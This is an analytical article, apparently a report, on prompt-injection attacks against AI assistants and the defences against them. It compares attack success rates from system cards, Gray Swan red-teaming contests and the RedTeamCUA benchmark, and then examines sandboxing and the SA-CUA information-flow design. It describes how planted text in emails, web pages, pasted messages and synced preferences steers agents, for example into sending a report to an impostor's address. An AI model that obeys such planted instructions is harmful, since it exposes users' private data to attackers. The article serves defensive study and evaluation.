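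Both writers noted that Apple's own assistant, Siri, is exempt from these screens. Apple therefore has a commercial interest in making other companies' assistants look dangerous, whether or not that influenced the design. The exemption also makes the warnings of little use for comparing Siri's risks with those of its competitors.

### Whether clearer warnings reduce harm

Apple says it aims to help users make informed decisions. This is easier than reducing harm, because a person can understand a warning and still accept the risk. For example, someone who has just installed an assistant to organize their email has already decided to let it read their email.

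The default button may therefore do more good than the warnings. A user who accepts "Choose Folders" and selects one folder limits the assistant's access without having to judge how likely an attack is. Pogorelec also describes an option to make an app ask each time it needs access. This resembles the "ask" rules in Yan's study, which kept the user involved but led to many approvals.

Neither kind of limit prevents hostile content from steering an assistant. An assistant with access only to the Mail folder can still read a hostile email there, although fewer other files should be exposed to theft. Folder permissions also don't cover what an assistant reaches through a connector. A user could refuse access to the Mail folder and then connect the same email account online, where the Mac would not show its count of exposed emails.

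Neither Yan's study nor Anthropic's tested whether clearer warnings reduce harm. Yan did not vary the wording of the requests, and recommends that future experiments do so. Anthropic changed the command in a request but not the explanation that came with it. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning people to the old or new Mac screens, recording what access they granted, and later comparing how much data they lost. Because confirmed losses are rare, researchers would probably have to expose the assistants to staged attacks or follow a very large number of users.

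Counting how many people refuse full access would be much easier, but it could overstate how much the new screens reduce harm. Suppose the screens lead 30 percent of users to choose a few folders instead. Harm would fall by less than 30 percent if those users were mostly cautious people who rarely let an assistant read anything from strangers, or if the folders they chose held the files an attacker wanted most.

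## How much model training and system design reduce attacks

Because people approve many requests they should refuse, an assistant needs protection that doesn't depend on their approval. Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions and add filters that look for them. They can also set limits outside the model to reduce the harm an assistant can do if it follows a planted instruction. Training and filters have pushed attack success rates close to zero in some tests. Limits outside the model can stop certain attacks whatever the model does, but they also block some of the user's own tasks.

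### One model's results in different tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives unusually detailed figures. Several come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests and makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. The extra safeguards in the table are probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browsing safeguards also include a check on each action.

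| Setting | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Contest entries that worked on several models | Up to 15 per attacker | 0.0% after 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Computer use | The same | Up to 15 per attacker | 4.1% after 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Computer use | Shade, after practice on the same 14 scenarios | 2,800 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
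| Browsing | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 1,100 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding | A stronger Shade, after practice on the same 40 scenarios | 8,000 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The attack success rates for a single model range from zero to 57 percent, so no single figure describes its resistance. The strength of the attacker explains part of the range. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained that version against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so its training covered the scenarios but not Fable 5.1.

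Probes helped much more against a single attempt than against a persistent attacker. They cut the stronger Shade's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters. But with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of them, compared with 38 without the probes. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive because real attackers seldom know the exact setup and risk being detected each time they retry. That is a fair point about an attack on one person, but someone who can message thousands of people gets many attempts while sending each person only one message.

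The zero success rate for browsing attacks is encouraging, and the safeguards in that test are available to Claude Cowork users. But the attacks were made for an older model, and the 1,100 attempts covered only 110 scenarios. The true success rate could be as high as 2.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence, when counted by scenario.

### How a filter can weaken resistance

In almost all the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was answering in its place. Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking and sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of requests, including all those where an attack succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to harm.

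A filter meant to stop people from misusing Claude therefore exposed users to a model that was easier to steer. The 2,826 requests are not a random sample, because the filter held back those that looked most like hacking. Those may have included the most effective attacks, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse if it had answered every request. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

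The older model, Opus 4.8, answered much less often outside coding, in about 10 percent of computer-use requests and 11 percent of browsing attempts, but 20 of the 29 successful browsing attacks worked on it.

Reasoning before acting made a similar difference. Only 0.18 percent of Shade's computer-use attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when it reasoned first, compared with 3.57 percent when it did not. In earlier reports, Gray Swan had mislabelled some of these runs, so results with thinking were labelled "without thinking."

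The ranking of models also changes from task to task. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of four Claude models in the coding and browsing tests without extra safeguards. In computer use, however, 2.25 percent of attacks against it succeeded, about thirty times the rate for Fable 5.1. A person choosing a model for safety would therefore need to know which tasks the assistant will perform.

### What training adds and what filters add

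An older Anthropic test separates the effects of model training and system design more clearly. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browsing environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 13.8 percent of the attacks it encountered, and the newer Opus 4.5 followed 8.0 percent. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to 1.9 and 1.4 percent. The safeguards reduced the rates more than the change of model did, and left little difference between the two models.

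Training has improved since then, even in cheaper models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. This matters because an assistant that sorts a mailbox every hour is likely to run on a cheap model.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the report, but it was more likely than earlier models to follow one kind of malicious instruction. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in. People often paste in emails, error messages and passages from websites, and the model receives them as part of the user's message. A model that has learned to distrust web pages but trust its user can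 therefore follow malicious instructions that the user copied from a web page.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, judges it moderately more capable than the last model. It may not be more resistant to attacks, since Opus 5.5 was also more capable than its predecessor but had the pasted-text problem.

### Contests and comparisons between companies

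Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to steer AI models with planted text. It developed a benchmark with model developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models, grouped into 37 scenarios that include theft of private data, destruction of data and unwanted payments.

An attacker had a 0.1 percent chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0 percent chance with 15. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.4 and 4.8 percent. The measured 4.8 percent is somewhat lower than the 5.8 percent expected if the 15 attempts were independent.

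Anthropic also reports results for other companies' models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among them, at 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. These results are not a clean ranking of makers, because Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard filters on, though without the probes, while it reached the other models through public services that may or may not have had their own safeguards. Anthropic also sensibly left out models that had been targets in the contests, since contestants tailor their attacks to the target and such models look worse than they otherwise would. Scores therefore depend heavily on which model's weaknesses the attackers studied.

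A single model's score can also change with the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate on Gray Swan's test as 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. By September it was 4.8 percent. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and began testing Opus 5 with the switch to an older model included.

That article's headline was based on another result, in which no browsing attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. In the September browsing test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios when Anthropic turned the extra safeguards off and in none when they were on, so "solved" is too strong a word for the model alone. The Decoder also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

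### Results on RedTeamCUA

RedTeamCUA is a benchmark that plants hostile content in tasks that combine web and desktop use. An agent might search a copy of a web forum for instructions on installing a program, then install it on the desktop. The planted text presents a harmful action, such as deleting a private file or sending out a contact list, as a necessary step. This makes it harder to resist than text unrelated to the task, because the agent has to read the hostile passage to do its work.

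*Qwen-CUA* (2026), by the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, describes a model trained specifically to operate computers from screenshots. RedTeamCUA attacks succeeded against it 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for the general-purpose Qwen3.7, and it also completed more of the legitimate tasks. The training rewarded it for finishing about 40,000 tasks whose outcomes a program could check. Practice at finishing the user's task may itself make a model harder to distract, but other differences between the two models could also explain the result.

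Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, adapted 65 RedTeamCUA tasks and removed clues, such as web addresses, that could reveal the test. With no added protection, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B fell for an attack in at least one of three runs on 46.2 percent of the tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate was 38.5 percent, but each task was run only once, so the lower rate does not prove that Luna is safer. Neither rate can be compared with the 16.4 percent for Qwen-CUA, because the tasks differ.

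The researchers also tried ten attacks they considered hard on two Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards on. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, but with so few attempts, its true failure rate on such attacks could still be as high as 26 percent. Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time by sending a sales report to an impostor whose email address looked like a colleague's. These failures are informative because the user had asked the model to send the report, so the only thing wrong with the planted message's request was the address.

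### Sandboxing and least privilege

System designers set limits outside the model on the assumption that some attack will steer it. The simplest limit is a sandbox around the assistant's programs. Under the related principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its job requires. An assistant that finds old invoices, for example, needs to read one folder but not to delete anything, run commands or send email.

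Neither measure makes planted text less persuasive, but both reduce the factors that come after steering in the formula for the chance of harm.

Microsoft advises people to keep OpenClaw off ordinary workstations. Running it on a spare computer or in a virtual machine protects the files on the main one, and an infected machine is easier to wipe if it holds nothing important. But if OpenClaw can still use the owner's mailbox, a hostile email can still make it forward private messages. To get the full benefit of isolation, owners would have to give it separate accounts with little in them, and it could then do little for them. The advice is easier to follow for a company evaluating OpenClaw than for a household that wants help with its own email.

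Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examine how well four open-source assistants apply such limits. They compare an assistant's model to an ordinary user of a shared computer, who may ask for anything but gets only what the operating system allows. The software around the model should then enforce the rules, as an operating system does.

The researchers chose the most popular project of each of four types: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs an existing assistant inside a restricted environment. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took control of that part could also get around the limits. Several protections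 failed against attackers with modest abilities.

Some of these assistants' protections are only instructions in text files that the model reads, and later text can override them. The safety principles that Wang, Tu and colleagues added to OpenClaw have this weakness. Nanobot's small codebase makes it easier to inspect but does not isolate its parts from one another.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that secure use currently requires detailed knowledge and careful configuration. This is a serious obstacle for consumers, who are the least likely to have that knowledge or to configure an assistant carefully.

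### How information-flow control works in SA-CUA

A sandbox limits all of the assistant's actions, whether the user or a stranger prompted them. Information-flow control is meant to distinguish between these two sources.

One way to separate tool access from untrusted content is to use two models. A planner selects actions and has access to the tools but never processes untrusted content, which goes to a reader that has no tools. This is fairly straightforward when content arrives through separate tools, because software can label an email as untrusted before any model processes it. It is harder for an assistant that works from screenshots, since a single image may show the mail program's Send button next to a message from an attacker.

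SA-CUA (Seip et al., October 2026) addresses this problem. Suppose a user wants the assistant to send a report to a colleague, and the inbox contains a message from an impostor with a similar address.

1. A classifier checks whether the request is specific enough. "Follow the instructions on the screen" is not, because it would let whoever wrote the screen's content define the task. SA-CUA returns such a request to the user.
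2. The software covers the whole screen and then uncovers the parts it can trust, such as the mail program's menus and buttons. The messages stay hidden.
3. The planner looks at this partly hidden screen and chooses the next step. If it needs something from a hidden part, such as the sender's address, it asks the reader for it.
4. The reader looks at the full screen and has to answer in the form the planner asked for, in this case an email address. It can't reply with a sentence.
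5. The planner receives a placeholder instead of the address. It can pass the hidden value on in its answer to the user, but it can't read the value or send anything to it.
6. To use the address, the planner has to get it approved. The software works out the right address from a trusted source, here the user's contact book, without looking at the one from the screen. It then compares the two. The impostor's address does not match, so the report does not go there.

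SA-CUA can click and type only in trusted parts of the screen. Without this rule, the planner could click a button drawn by a hostile page.

#### Deciding what to uncover

A part of the screen is untrusted if anyone other than the website's operator can change what it displays. For example, the time of a forum post is untrusted because the author chose when to post, while the word "created" next to it is trusted.

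A separate model writes the rules for uncovering each type of page. It works from the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's elements that screen readers also use. SA-CUA first replaces the text in this description with its length, so the page's wording can't lead the model to trust it. A second check, which uses the text, can remove rules but not add them.

SA-CUA starts with everything hidden, so a missing rule makes the assistant less useful but does not expose it to attack. An earlier design, untrusted content masking, started with everything visible and hid what looked untrusted. In a comparison on web pages, untrusted content masking left 37 to 44 percent of the untrusted free text visible, depending on the model that wrote the rules, while SA-CUA hid all of it.

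#### Why the check has to be independent

Earlier designs relied more on the fourth step, on the theory that an email address or a date is too short to contain a command. But the impostor's address is a valid email address, and it can do harm without containing a command if it replaces the correct one.

SA-CUA determines what the address should be before it processes the candidate address, and an ordinary program then compares the two. Asking another model to check the address would be less secure, because an attacker could write the address to persuade that model too. With SA-CUA, an attacker can make the check fail, which stops the task, but can't get a chosen address through it.

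### How SA-CUA performed

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier two-model design whose planner writes its whole plan before work begins and never sees the screen. The figures below are for Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. In the WASP tests, the attacker plants hostile text in forum posts and software projects. In the substitution tests, the attacker swaps a value the task needs, as the impostor did with the address. The last two rows cover ordinary tasks with no attack.

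| Test | Tasks | Attacks that worked on the unprotected agent | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | 42 | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| RedTeamCUA | 65 | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Value substitution | 78 | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld | 36 | No attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| UCM-B | 99 | No attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

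No attack worked on SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA. SA-CUA completed 86.2 percent of the RedTeamCUA tasks, and CaMeL-CUA completed 18.5 percent. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, SA-CUA completed 81.5 percent and CaMeL-CUA 27.7 percent, again with no successful attacks.

The design that made CaMeL-CUA resistant to attacks also made it much less useful. Its plans often failed after small unexpected problems, such as a link that was not clickable, and its planner had no access to the screen to find another way.

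The comparison slightly favored SA-CUA, because the researchers built its checks with these tests in mind and adapted CaMeL-CUA to run in their own setup. SA-CUA's lead of 68 percentage points would probably shrink on tasks that its designers had not considered, but it is unlikely to disappear.

The attack tests also favor SA-CUA because, in the substitution tests, the researchers made sure that the correct value was available from a trusted source. No check could have succeeded without one, and everyday tasks don't guarantee one. In the tests without attacks, which include tasks that depend on information nobody can verify, SA-CUA completed only about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Those results may be a better guide to what a user would notice.

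The zero is stronger evidence than a zero from a model that has only learned to resist, because a planner that never receives hostile text can't obey it. It is uncertain whether SA-CUA always hides that text. The researchers labelled 160 screens by hand and found no dangerous mistakes, but the screens came from only 18 websites and 13 programs. If mistakes depend mainly on the site or program, up to 9 percent of other sites and programs could have one, at 95 percent confidence. The attackers also prepared their text in advance and could not see the user's request, so the tests do not show how well SA-CUA would resist someone who had studied its rules.

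### Where the guarantee stops

SA-CUA guarantees that only certain sources can direct the assistant, provided those sources are trustworthy. They are the user's request, the operating system, the programs' own menus, and a list of approved websites and contacts. Seip and colleagues exclude attacks that take over any of these sources.

SA-CUA distinguishes the user's words from a stranger's by the route they take, so it can't detect a stranger who uses the user's route. Someone who has broken into the user's account may be able to write the request, and the planner would then treat it as the user's. The later checks would not help, because they compare each value with the request, and the attacker would have supplied both.

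Altered settings raise the same problem, and it lasts longer. In Pentera's demonstration, the hostile text was in preferences that Anthropic copies to each of the user's devices. If a product built on SA-CUA gave such preferences to the planner as part of the user's instructions, they would count as trusted. SA-CUA's hiding of untrusted parts of the screen would not help, because the preferences would never have been on the screen. Similarly, if an attacker had changed an entry in the contact book, the check would approve the false address and reject the real one.

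A designer could trust preferences less than typed requests, for instance by letting them affect the tone of an answer but not the use of tools. That would block Pentera's attack, but it would also block a preference such as "save my receipts in the tax folder". The designer could instead require confirmation on the device whenever a setting that affects tools changes. People rarely change such settings, so these requests should cause less fatigue than approving every action.

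In a more ordinary case, a user pastes a stranger's message into a request. SA-CUA has no basis for hiding that message, so safety again depends on the model's own resistance, and Opus 5.5 became less resistant to attacks in pasted text. Training and information-flow control therefore can't simply replace one another, and both are less effective in this case.

SA-CUA makes some exceptions of its own. It treats GitHub, where anyone can publish software, as a reference for checking values, because many tasks would otherwise be impossible. It also leaves many prices, dates and ratings visible on the grounds that such short items can't express a command. But a seller's false rating might still lead the planner to choose the wrong product, and Seip and colleagues themselves argue that a single bit of untrusted information can change what a planner does.

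Finally, the guarantee covers who directs the assistant, not what it reveals. Even without an attacker, SA-CUA could include private information in a public post while carrying out a legitimate request, and it has no check for this.

### What the protection costs

The largest drawback is that the assistant can no longer do some tasks. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a laptop in a certain condition. Often the seller's description is the only evidence of the condition, so SA-CUA can't buy the laptop by itself. Paying a bill could be difficult for the same reason. If the supplier's account number appears only in the invoice, the assistant would need a saved record of that supplier before it could pay. A careful person would probably want it to stop there for a first payment, but stopping would be irritating for a five-dollar purchase.

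SA-CUA at least fails safely. In the substitution tests, 49.1 percent of its runs with Qwen achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's, compared with 17.9 percent of the unprotected agent's runs. But to users, many of the extra failures would look like an assistant giving up too easily, and they may use a less cautious one if they have it.

SA-CUA also requires someone to list the trusted websites and contacts and keep the list current. A shorter list makes more tasks fail, while a longer one gives an attacker more trusted sources to take over. Users also have to make more specific requests than they may be used to. In return, SA-CUA does not interrupt them for approval during the task, which avoids confirmation fatigue.

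The design also costs more to run. With Luna, successful tasks took 7.5 times as many tokens as with the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times when the system could reuse earlier processing. Much of the increase comes from the long instructions that explain the design to the planner, and training a model for the job might shorten them. CaMeL-CUA used a fifth as many tokens as the unprotected agent, but it mostly completed a few types of task.

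Compatibility may be harder to improve. SA-CUA depends on programs to describe their screens accurately to accessibility software, but many programs leave elements out, and SA-CUA hides those elements. The researchers tested it on Linux, so a Windows or Mac version would have to work with a different accessibility system. Even in their tests, it hid 62 to 77 percent of the elements it could have safely shown, depending on which model wrote the rules. As a result, the assistant may fail to find a button that the user can see.
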